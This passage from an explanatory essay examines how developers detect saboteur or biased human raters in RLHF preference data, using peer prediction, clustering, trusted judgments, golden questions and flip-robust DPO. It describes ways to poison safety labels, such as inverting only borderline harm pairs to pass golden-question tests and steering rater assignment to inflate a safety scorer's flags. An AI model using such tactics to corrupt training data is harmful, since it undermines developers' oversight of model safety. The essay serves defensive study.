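The median offers some protection against saboteurs. Suppose saboteurs label every response harmless and always forecast that 100% of the other raters will say "harmful". On a harmful response, the ordinary surprisingly popular rule gives the wrong answer once they make up about 12% of the pool, and the median rule does so once they make up about 17%. Choosing the answer whose supporters have the highest average truth-serum score is even riskier. That score has no lower limit, so Riley warns that one person with an absurd forecast can eliminate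 an answer even if everyone else is honest.

None of these rules solves the 70/30 case. Riley assumes that an answer is more common when it is right than when it is wrong. In the harm example, raters say "harmful" more often about harmful responses (40% against 10%), so the assumption holds despite the bias. In the 70/30 pool, 38% of raters choose the first response when it is better and 62% choose it when it is worse. A vote for a response is therefore evidence against it, but the raters don't know this. If they all believe that raters are right 80% of the time, each expects 68% of the others to agree. The average forecast for the better response is then 46%, but its actual share is only 38%, so the rule picks the worse response.

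The minority could prevail if it knew it was a minority and if the majority greatly overestimated its own support. Suppose the accurate raters know how the pool splits and expect only 43% of raters to agree with them. If the biased raters still expect 68% of raters to agree with them, the rule fails. If they expect 90%, the average forecast for the better response drops to 32% and the rule succeeds. A developer can't count on the majority being that overconfident.

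### Sorting raters into groups

Instead of deciding which answer is right, a developer can first find out whether the pool contains groups that judge differently. Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, adapt the correlated agreement score to such a pool. Their method has three steps:

1. The developer clusters raters by how they report, so that people in the same cluster have similar patterns.
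2. For each pair of clusters, and within each cluster, the developer estimates a separate delta matrix, which records the answers that tend to occur together.
3. The developer scores each rater against a peer as usual, but with the matrix for their two clusters.

Clustering reduces the number of matrices to estimate from 4,950, one for each pair in a pool of 100 raters, to just three if the raters are grouped into two clusters. On eight crowdsourcing datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that a small number of clusters described the raters reasonably well. They also proved that no plan raters agree on before the tasks are assigned can earn them more than answering honestly, apart from a margin that reflects errors in the clusters and the estimates.

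Agarwal and colleagues expect the ordinary bonus-penalty score to work for most mixed crowds on two-answer questions. Two opposed blocs are an exception, which the paper illustrates with four raters in two like-minded pairs. On the harm pairs in the 70/30 pool, the clustered score treats agreement as normal within a bloc and disagreement as normal between blocs, so every rater scores 0.18. This stops the accurate minority from looking dishonest, but it would do the same for a bloc of saboteurs. The paper's own illustration includes a "contrarian" cluster of students who swap good grades for bad ones, and the method learns to reward them for it.

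The clusters still help an investigator, who can look into one question about two blocs instead of 100 questions about individuals. But the developer has to cluster on the harm pairs alone. The blocs agree as usual on the other 180 pairs, so clustering on all 200 would barely separate them.

A method can allow for different kinds of rater without allowing for bias. In *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds*, Han, Ruan and colleagues (2021) design payments for crowds in which experts hold detailed probabilities and other people have only rough impressions. Their method assumes that everyone errs independently and that the developer already knows how each group's impressions relate to the truth, but here the developer lacks that knowledge.

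### What real ratings show

Real ratings suggest that unreliable raters can all lean the same way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for raters who contradicted themselves in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted a contradiction whenever someone gave two very similar items scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater scored one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm and a reworded version 0.

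The researchers argue that many such answers aren't preferences at all. They examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", survey researchers' term for answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot.

The contradictions in PluriHarms did not cancel out over many raters, as random ones largely would. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts an average of 13 points less harmful than the other half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

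That result doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Part of the link between consistency and severity could also come from the scale. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has less room to contradict themselves than someone who uses the middle of the scale. If so, removing inconsistent raters would favour severe raters whether or not they judged more carefully.

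A consistency check would also miss the biased majority in the 70/30 example, since people can be consistent in a mistaken view. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about instructions. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer repeated questions the same way and pass the check, even if the developer meant something else.

Raters' identities and backgrounds may also cause shared errors or legitimate disagreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* reviews several studies of this. Sap and colleagues found that people's beliefs and identities influence which language they label as toxic. Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models match the judgments of Western, white, college-educated and younger people more closely than those of others. If a developer recruits mainly from such a group, agreement scores will compare everyone else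 with that group's judgments.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits explained little about which raters were inconsistent. This is compatible with the earlier studies, because background may influence what someone considers harmful without making them less reliable. The finding also means that a developer can't screen out unreliable raters by recruiting a particular kind of person.

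*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, which reviews these studies, also hypothesizes that long exposure to distressing or stressful work shifts what raters reward. The shift could occur while they compare responses or carry over from other jobs, such as content moderation. Averaging removes such effects only if they cancel out. If raters picked the better response 80% of the time when rested but 30% when distressed, and 70% of the labels came from distressed raters, the better response would win only 45% of the time, even if raters made their errors independently.

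These percentages are invented, and nobody has yet shown that the effect exists in preference data. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less comes from people who compare responses. The paper sets out predictions and an audit to test them, but preference datasets seldom record what a rater had seen earlier, how long they had worked or whether they had taken a break.

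### When is a dissenting rater wrong?

The 70/30 example assumes that every pair has a right answer. Whether that is true depends on what the developer wants raters for. Coyne distinguishes three roles, and one of them divides into two for this purpose:

| Role of the rater | What the developer wants to learn | Is disagreement a sign of error? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer | What the developer would have chosen | Yes, if the rater disagrees with the developer |
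| Evidence about a fact | Whether, for example, a stated dose is safe | Often, but the majority can be wrong too |
| Evidence about a community's views | How opinion divides among its members | No, if the sample is representative |
| Authority | What a representative group decides the model should do | No, within the bounds of a reasonable judgment |

InstructGPT's raters were meant to apply OpenAI's judgment, so it was reasonable for OpenAI to check their labels against its own researchers'. If 70% of such raters misread the policy on harm, they are still wrong, and the developer can overrule them. But if raters have the authority to decide what counts as harmful, the same majority may have made a legitimate decision that the developer dislikes.

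A single question about harm can involve several of these roles. Whether a chemical is toxic at a given dose is a matter of fact, and Coyne would seek evidence from people able to judge it. Whether a joke is offensive depends on a community's standards. Coyne holds that people with authority to represent the public should decide whether a model takes a side in a political controversy. Coyne therefore recommends collecting each kind of judgment separately, with its own raters, instructions and checks.

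Developers often leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI told its raters to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own view. Two honest raters who answer that question differently will disagree systematically, and an agreement score may flag the one who chose the less popular reading.

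A rater may not report the opposite of what they believe in any of these roles. A saboteur misinforms the developer when raters are supposed to provide evidence, and misrepresents the people they are supposed to speak for when raters serve as an authority. But a developer who removes raters for dissenting will remove sincere dissenters along with the saboteurs.

### Should a developer remove dissenters?

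The case for removal is strongest when the developer has good reason to trust the majority. If 70% of raters are careful on harm pairs and 30% deliberately invert their labels, removing the minority raises the better response's win rate from 62% to 80% and the Bradley-Terry reward gap from 0.49 to 1.39. Keeping those raters for the sake of diversity would produce a worse model and benefit no one.

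But if the 30% are the accurate raters, removing them lowers the better response's win rate from 38% to 20%. The reward gap moves from −0.49 to −1.39, so the trained model favours the worse response almost three times as strongly. The agreement scores are the same in both cases, and removing these raters also discards the only labels that could have revealed the mistake.

Removing raters can also defeat the purpose of recruiting a varied pool. Coyne objects to developers who present raters as representatives of the public and then drop those who disagree with the developer or with one another. These developers keep control of the standard while appearing to share responsibility for it. Coyne discusses an alternative called jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues that models each rater separately and makes the developer choose explicitly which groups should decide a question and in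 what proportion. People can still dispute that choice, but the method doesn't average away anyone's dissent.

Ghafouri and colleagues offer inconsistency as a ground for excluding raters. It is a better ground than disagreement, since a rater can contradict everyone else and still be consistent. Even so, their results are a reason to compare the labels before and after exclusion. If exclusion changes the verdict on harm for nearly one prompt in five, the developer has changed the standard for harm as well as reduced the noise.

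Disagreement with the majority is reason enough to investigate raters, but removing them is justified only when evidence other than the votes supports the majority on that kind of pair. Until the developer has that evidence, it is safer to keep the dissenters' labels and leave the disputed pairs out of training. A few trusted judgments on those pairs could then show which group is right.

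## What can trusted judgments and collection rules add?

When two blocs of raters disagree about harm, their reports can't show which bloc is right, but a few trusted judgments can. Suppose the blocs give opposite verdicts on every pair, one bloc is always right, and a trusted judge is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The developer asks the judge about five pairs and sides with the bloc that matches the judge more often. This picks the right bloc unless the judge errs on three or more of the five pairs, so the probability of success is

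$$\sum_{m=3}^{5}\binom{5}{m}\,0.9^m\,0.1^{5-m} = 0.991$$

One check would succeed 90% of the time, three checks 97.2% and seven checks 99.7%. These rates don't depend on the number of raters, so five checks work as well for 100,000 raters as for 100.

Checking raters one by one requires far more trusted judgments. If 100 raters all worked on different pairs and the developer ignored the blocs, five checks per rater would take 500 trusted judgments and give only a 42% chance of classifying all 100 raters correctly. Raising that chance to 99% would take 13 checks per rater, or 1,300 in total.

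Trusted judgments can also resolve the 70/30 pool, in which 70% of raters honestly misjudge the pairs about harm. Each accurate rater is right on only 80% of those pairs, but the majority of the 30 accurate raters is almost always right, and the majority of the 70 biased raters is almost always wrong. The two majorities therefore disagree on nearly every harm pair, much as in the simple case. The developer has to check pairs on which the blocs disagree, because five pairs drawn at random from all 200 would have a 59% chance of including none about harm.

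### Finding the groups when raters share few pairs

In a large project, two raters may never judge the same pair, so the developer can't sort them into blocs by comparing their judgments directly. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, solve this problem for raters who score the quality of items, even if reliable raters are a minority and the others collude with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave.

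The method relies on reliable raters giving similar answers. If they make up a share $\alpha$ of the pool, they form one large group, and there can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of that size. With 30% reliable raters, that means at most three candidates. To apply the method to preference pairs, a developer can treat each pair as an item that scores 1 if the first response is better and 0 otherwise:

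1. The developer assigns pairs to raters at random and enters their reports in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair. Most cells are empty.
2. A program fills in a second table, which estimates the pairs on which each rater would favour the first response. It fits the submitted reports as closely as possible while limiting the nuclear norm, a measure that stays small when a few patterns explain all the rows. This technique is called low-rank matrix recovery. It gives reliable raters similar rows even if they judged different pairs.
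3. The developer judges a few randomly chosen pairs. The raters have already submitted their reports, so saboteurs can't adapt to these judgments.
4. The developer compares every completed row with the trusted judgments, keeps the best-matching share $\alpha$ of the rows, and averages them to produce the final answers.

The second step lets saboteurs influence the reliable raters' rows, because the program uses everyone's reports to fill the gaps. Most of the proof shows that the limit on the nuclear norm keeps this influence small. The program also selects the same number of items in every row. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top marks to half of the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave top marks to the best tenth.

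Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the method succeeds with 99% probability if each rater judges $k$ items and the developer judges $k_0$, where, apart from constant factors,

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\epsilon^4}, \qquad k_0 \ge \frac{\log\!\big(1/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)\big)}{\beta\,\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of items the developer wants to select, and $\epsilon$ is how far the selected items' average quality may fall below that of the best possible selection. Neither requirement grows with the size of the project.

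The requirements are still large. With 30% reliable raters, half of the items to be selected and a tolerance of 0.1, the formulas give about 840 trusted judgments and 740,000 judgments per rater, leaving out the unstated constants. The researchers say the number of judgments per rater is probably higher than necessary, while the number of trusted judgments required from the developer is close to the minimum. The tolerance also matters for detecting selective raters, because harm pairs are 10% of the illustrative project and a tolerance of 0.1 would allow all of them to be wrong.

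### What counts as reliable

The guarantee requires each reliable rater's report to be independent of the other reports, given the item's quality. Reliable raters who copy the same AI model violate this condition. Reliable raters must also, on average, rank items roughly as the developer would. They can be harsher or more lenient than the developer, and someone who is right only 60% of the time still qualifies. Raters who share a bias about harm don't qualify on harm pairs, even if they are honest.

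Steinhardt and colleagues also explain why the developer must supply some judgments. If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, saboteurs can imitate the reliable ones exactly, except that they shuffle which items they call good. Each group then has the same internal agreement and pattern of errors, so the developer can tell them apart only by using an outside judgment.

Later work reduces the number of reliable raters needed. In Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, each rater judges $r$ items and reliable raters err independently with probability $p$. The developer can recover nearly all the right answers from a fixed number of verified ones if the reliable share satisfies

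$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

If the share of reliable raters is below this limit, the other raters can make the data completely uninformative. When reliable raters never err and everyone judges ten items, one reliable rater in 1,000 is enough. But the number of raters must grow roughly as the number of items to the power $r$, where $r$ is the number of items each rater judges. With 200 pairs, a 20% error rate and three pairs per rater, more than 24% of raters must be reliable, and around eight million raters are needed.

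In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2021) train a classifier from labels and pairwise comparisons when most raters may be adversarial. Suppose 30% of raters are reliable and err 1% of the time. Saboteurs and the reliable raters who err on a given question make up only about 70% of the pool, so any larger majority must be right. If the majority is smaller, the developer asks a trusted judge for the answer and removes everyone who got it wrong, at least 30% of the pool. A few such questions remove most of the saboteurs.

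This process could also remove reliable raters who made an honest mistake. The proof therefore requires their error rate to be below $\alpha/16$, or about 1.9% in this example. Careful raters in the illustrative project make mistakes ten times as often. The proof also requires that the trusted judge is never wrong.

### Do spot checks work better without peer prediction?

A developer who can obtain trusted judgments might use them to check a random share of each rater's reports and set pay accordingly. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that scoring the remaining reports by peer prediction can require more checks than paying a fixed amount for each unchecked report.

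Suppose raters in the illustrative project can read carefully or judge by length, which is easy to see but unrelated to quality. Careful reading costs them 6 cents of effort per pair, and the developer pays a dollar per bonus-penalty point. Against a trusted judge who is always right, a careful rater scores 0.30 and a rater who judges by length scores 0. If the developer checks a share $p$ of reports and pays a fixed amount for the rest, careful work pays when

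$$0.30p > 0.06, \quad \text{or } p > 20\%$$

If peer prediction sets the pay for unchecked reports, a pool of careful raters earns 0.18 on each, but a pool that judges by length earns 0.50. For careful work by everyone to pay better,

$$0.30p + 0.18(1-p) - 0.06 > 0.50(1-p), \quad \text{or } p > 61\%$$

When everyone else judges by length, persuading one rater to start reading would require checking 70% of reports. If unchecked reports earn fixed pay, the others' behaviour doesn't affect a rater's decision to read. Gao and colleagues had already combined checks with fixed pay in a large university class, and found over three years that it worked well.

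The proof assumes that trusted judgments are unbiased, though they may be noisy, and that raters can observe a feature such as length without effort. In the main model, every rater sees this feature identically, and it is unrelated to quality. The theorem applies when, without any checks, raters would earn more by reporting the feature than by reporting honestly, even if careful work took no effort.

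Xu and colleagues measure peer prediction by the share of tasks a developer would otherwise have to check. They object to three parts of the model, two of which concern payments. First, Gao and colleagues add up payments task by task, although ranking raters and paying by rank can motivate them for less money. Second, the model fixes the payment for a checked answer, although the required check rate depends partly on the size of the payments. In the example, doubling the payment for a checked answer would lower the required rate from 20% to 10% with fixed pay for unchecked reports, and from 61% to 41% with peer prediction.

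The third objection is that lazy raters agree perfectly if they all see the same free signal. Under the theorem's conditions, peer prediction is then equivalent to no checks at all. It does much better in Xu and colleagues' simulations because raters who make no effort there answer at random, so they agree no more often than chance would predict.

Preference raters have signals that take little effort to observe, and Xu and colleagues accept that these make Gao and colleagues' result potentially "a very strong critique". Xu and colleagues give the example of a rater who rewards responses for sounding authoritative instead of being true. Conditioning on AI labels or length can remove such a signal only if the developer knows what it is. They also find that peer prediction is equivalent to fewer checks when raters make little effort, because the ratings of each rater's peers are then less informative.

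The dispute is about how to motivate raters, so it matters less for an audit of labels they have already submitted. An auditor can use disagreements between raters to choose which pairs a trusted judge should examine. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar idea for future work, making the chance of a check depend on what raters report.

### Hiding known answers among ordinary pairs

Developers can also prepare golden questions, which are pairs with known answers, and mix them into a rater's ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing pairs that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. A rater's answer reveals little about their care if people would split evenly on the pair, and raters who can spot the test questions may pay attention only to those.

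Experts can review pairs selected with a reward model, which are those on which the model is most confident. On most of six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the human label for over 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs.

Liu and colleagues tested this approach with 90 people on Prolific. Some golden questions were realistic pairs, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared accuracy on ordinary pairs between people who got every golden question right and those who missed at least one. The gap was larger when the golden questions were realistic, so the realistic ones were better at identifying careful raters.

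Adding more golden questions helps less when raters adjust their effort to the test. Liu and colleagues analyse a contract that pays a bonus for passing a test of $n$ questions. If raters' effort were fixed, the influence of luck would shrink exponentially as $n$ grew. But raters can respond to a more precise test by working just hard enough to pass, so the variance of the outcome shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. Increasing the test from 100 to 10,000 questions reduces the variance about 14-fold. They recommend a few tens to a hundred questions, since raters can more easily game a small set.

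A selective rater could pass this test. Suppose careful raters get 95% of golden questions right, the pass mark is 40 out of 50, and five of the questions are about harm. A rater who inverts only on harm would average 43 correct answers and nearly always pass. Scoring the five harm questions separately would expose this rater, just as scoring harm pairs separately did with peer comparisons. But a more careful saboteur could answer the obvious cases honestly and invert only on borderline ones, which the test leaves out because golden questions must have a clear answer.

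Comparing models of known unequal quality has a similar weakness. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li assume that a user chooses the better model's response with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive person would choose it, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If $\mu$ is 0.7, an attentive user chooses the better model 70% of the time, and a user who clicks at random does so 50% of the time. The developer can estimate $\eta$ without reading any prompts or responses.

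A rater who inverts on one prompt in ten would choose the better model 66% of the time instead of 70%, and their estimated attentiveness would be 0.8. Over 200 prompts, chance alone typically moves an attentive user's rate by about three percentage points, so a four-point drop is weak evidence. A rater who inverts every choice would need an attentiveness of −1, which is outside the statistical model's range. The filter would probably remove this person as inattentive without identifying the inversion.

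The method also needs trusted judgments to set $\mu$. A user who chooses the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive to a small difference in quality or mostly inattentive to a large one. Cai and Li propose having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples. The better model overall might still produce more harmful responses, and users who preferred the safer response would then look less attentive.

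### Who judges which pairs

Random assignment limits what colluding raters can do before the developer scores anyone. With five raters per pair, the 100 raters in the illustrative project can cover 4,000 pairs. If ten of them collude and can choose their pairs, they can form a majority of three on about 667. If the developer assigns pairs at random, the ten will have a majority on only about 27.

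The developer also needs enough overlap between raters to compare them. Steinhardt and colleagues assign items at random but limit both the number of items per rater and the number of raters per item, so that no single rater or item has too much influence. Random assignment is less useful for specialised subjects that only a few people can judge.

The way items are assigned to raters can bias a model even if every rater is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, studied an organiser who chooses which raters judge which items but can't change any judgments. The organiser used raters' past judgments to steer the result while keeping each person's workload, the number of judgments per item and the required demographic mix the same.

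The researchers simulated this with existing human ratings of chatbot safety. In one test, a safety scorer flagged 15.64% of new responses as unsafe when trained on neutral assignments and 72.37% when trained on steered ones. In another test, the share rose only from 0% to 5.02%. They also compared steering with six other neutral assignments in two further designs. The rate rose by about nine percentage points in one design and six points in the other, but the second increase was within the margin of error.

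The largest effect came from a small dataset in which 104 people each judged three of 104 conversations. With so few judgments per conversation, the choice of rater matters a great deal. But neutral assignments to the same people produced models that disagreed on only about 5% of decisions, so ordinary variation does not explain the jump to 72%.

Steering also worked in a second task, where people rated hazards in road videos. It moved a model's predicted ratings about 3.5 points up or down on a 100-point scale. The researchers then set half of the assignments by a public rule that ignored raters' judgments. This reduced the gap between models steered up and those steered down from 7.0 points to 2.8, without reducing anyone's participation. Quotas on the kinds of content each person judged also narrowed the gap for videos, but had no clear effect on the safety scores.

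No method of scoring raters would expose this manipulation, because no rater did anything wrong. An auditor who sees only the number of raters and their groups would also miss it. The audit has to cover the assignment rule and the information available to whoever applied it. A developer can make the audit easier by recording both before collection starts.

### Training that tolerates flipped labels

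A developer who can't identify the saboteurs can still limit their effect on the trained model. Yang and colleagues propose a method for Direct Preference Optimization that removes the pairs on which a flipped label would do the most damage, without trying to work out which labels someone has flipped.

In the class of models they analyse, the effect of flipping a label is proportional to the distance between numerical descriptions of the two responses. The developer can therefore calculate it before training, without knowing which response is better. If at most $K$ of the $N$ labels are wrong, the developer removes the $K$ pairs with the largest possible effects. At every step of training, the difference from training on the full, unaltered data is then at most

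$$B + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where $B$ is the error caused by removing pairs even if nobody flipped a label, and $\delta$ is the largest possible effect of a flip among the remaining pairs. A softer version keeps the high-impact pairs but gives them less weight.

In one experiment, the researchers flipped 30% of 160,000 labels, choosing the pairs with the greatest impact. They measured how far each trained model's choices were from those of a model trained on the original labels, where 0 means identical. Ordinary training scored 0.155, the softer version 0.064 and full removal 0.018. The advantage was much smaller against an attack aimed at a particular outcome. Removing pairs and adding a penalty that kept the model near its starting point scored 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

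The developer has to estimate $K$ in advance. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards more good data. When few labels were flipped, the method's own distortion could outweigh its benefit. The proofs and main experiments also use a much simpler model than a full chatbot.

Removing high-impact pairs could harm safety training. A refusal and a detailed answer to a dangerous question may differ from each other more than two versions of a recipe do. If so, the method would remove many of the pairs that teach a model to avoid harm. The guarantee also uses the original labels as its standard, so it doesn't correct a bias that most raters honestly share.

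### Who checks the trusted judge?

In the two-bloc example, the trusted judge's occasional errors were unrelated to the subject. Suppose instead that the judge shares the majority's bias and is right on only 20% of harm pairs. Five checks would then pick the wrong bloc 94% of the time, and 15 checks would pick it 99.6% of the time. More checks help when the judge is noisy but unbiased. If such a judge were right 60% of the time, it would take about 130 checks to pick the right bloc with 99% probability.

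Golden questions can have the same problem without anyone noticing. A reward model trained on biased labels may be most confident where most raters share the bias. The accuracy figure of over 90% doesn't rule this out, because it measures agreement with human labels. If the developer tested new raters on golden questions chosen this way, it would reject people who lacked the bias.

A second expert provides some protection. Two experts who are each right 90% of the time and err independently agree on 82% of pairs, so much lower agreement would be a warning. High agreement is less reassuring, because experts with the same training or employer may make the same mistakes.

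The developer can sometimes avoid this problem by using a different kind of evidence, such as running a program to see whether its code works or checking a medical reference to see whether a dose is safe. For questions about a community's standards, the trusted judges should come from that community.

Relying on a few trusted judgments also gives each one more influence. In the two-bloc example, a dishonest judge could discredit every accurate rater with three false answers. A developer can reduce this risk by dividing the checks among several people, choosing the disputed pairs by a rule fixed in advance, and hiding the blocs' verdicts until the judges have answered.
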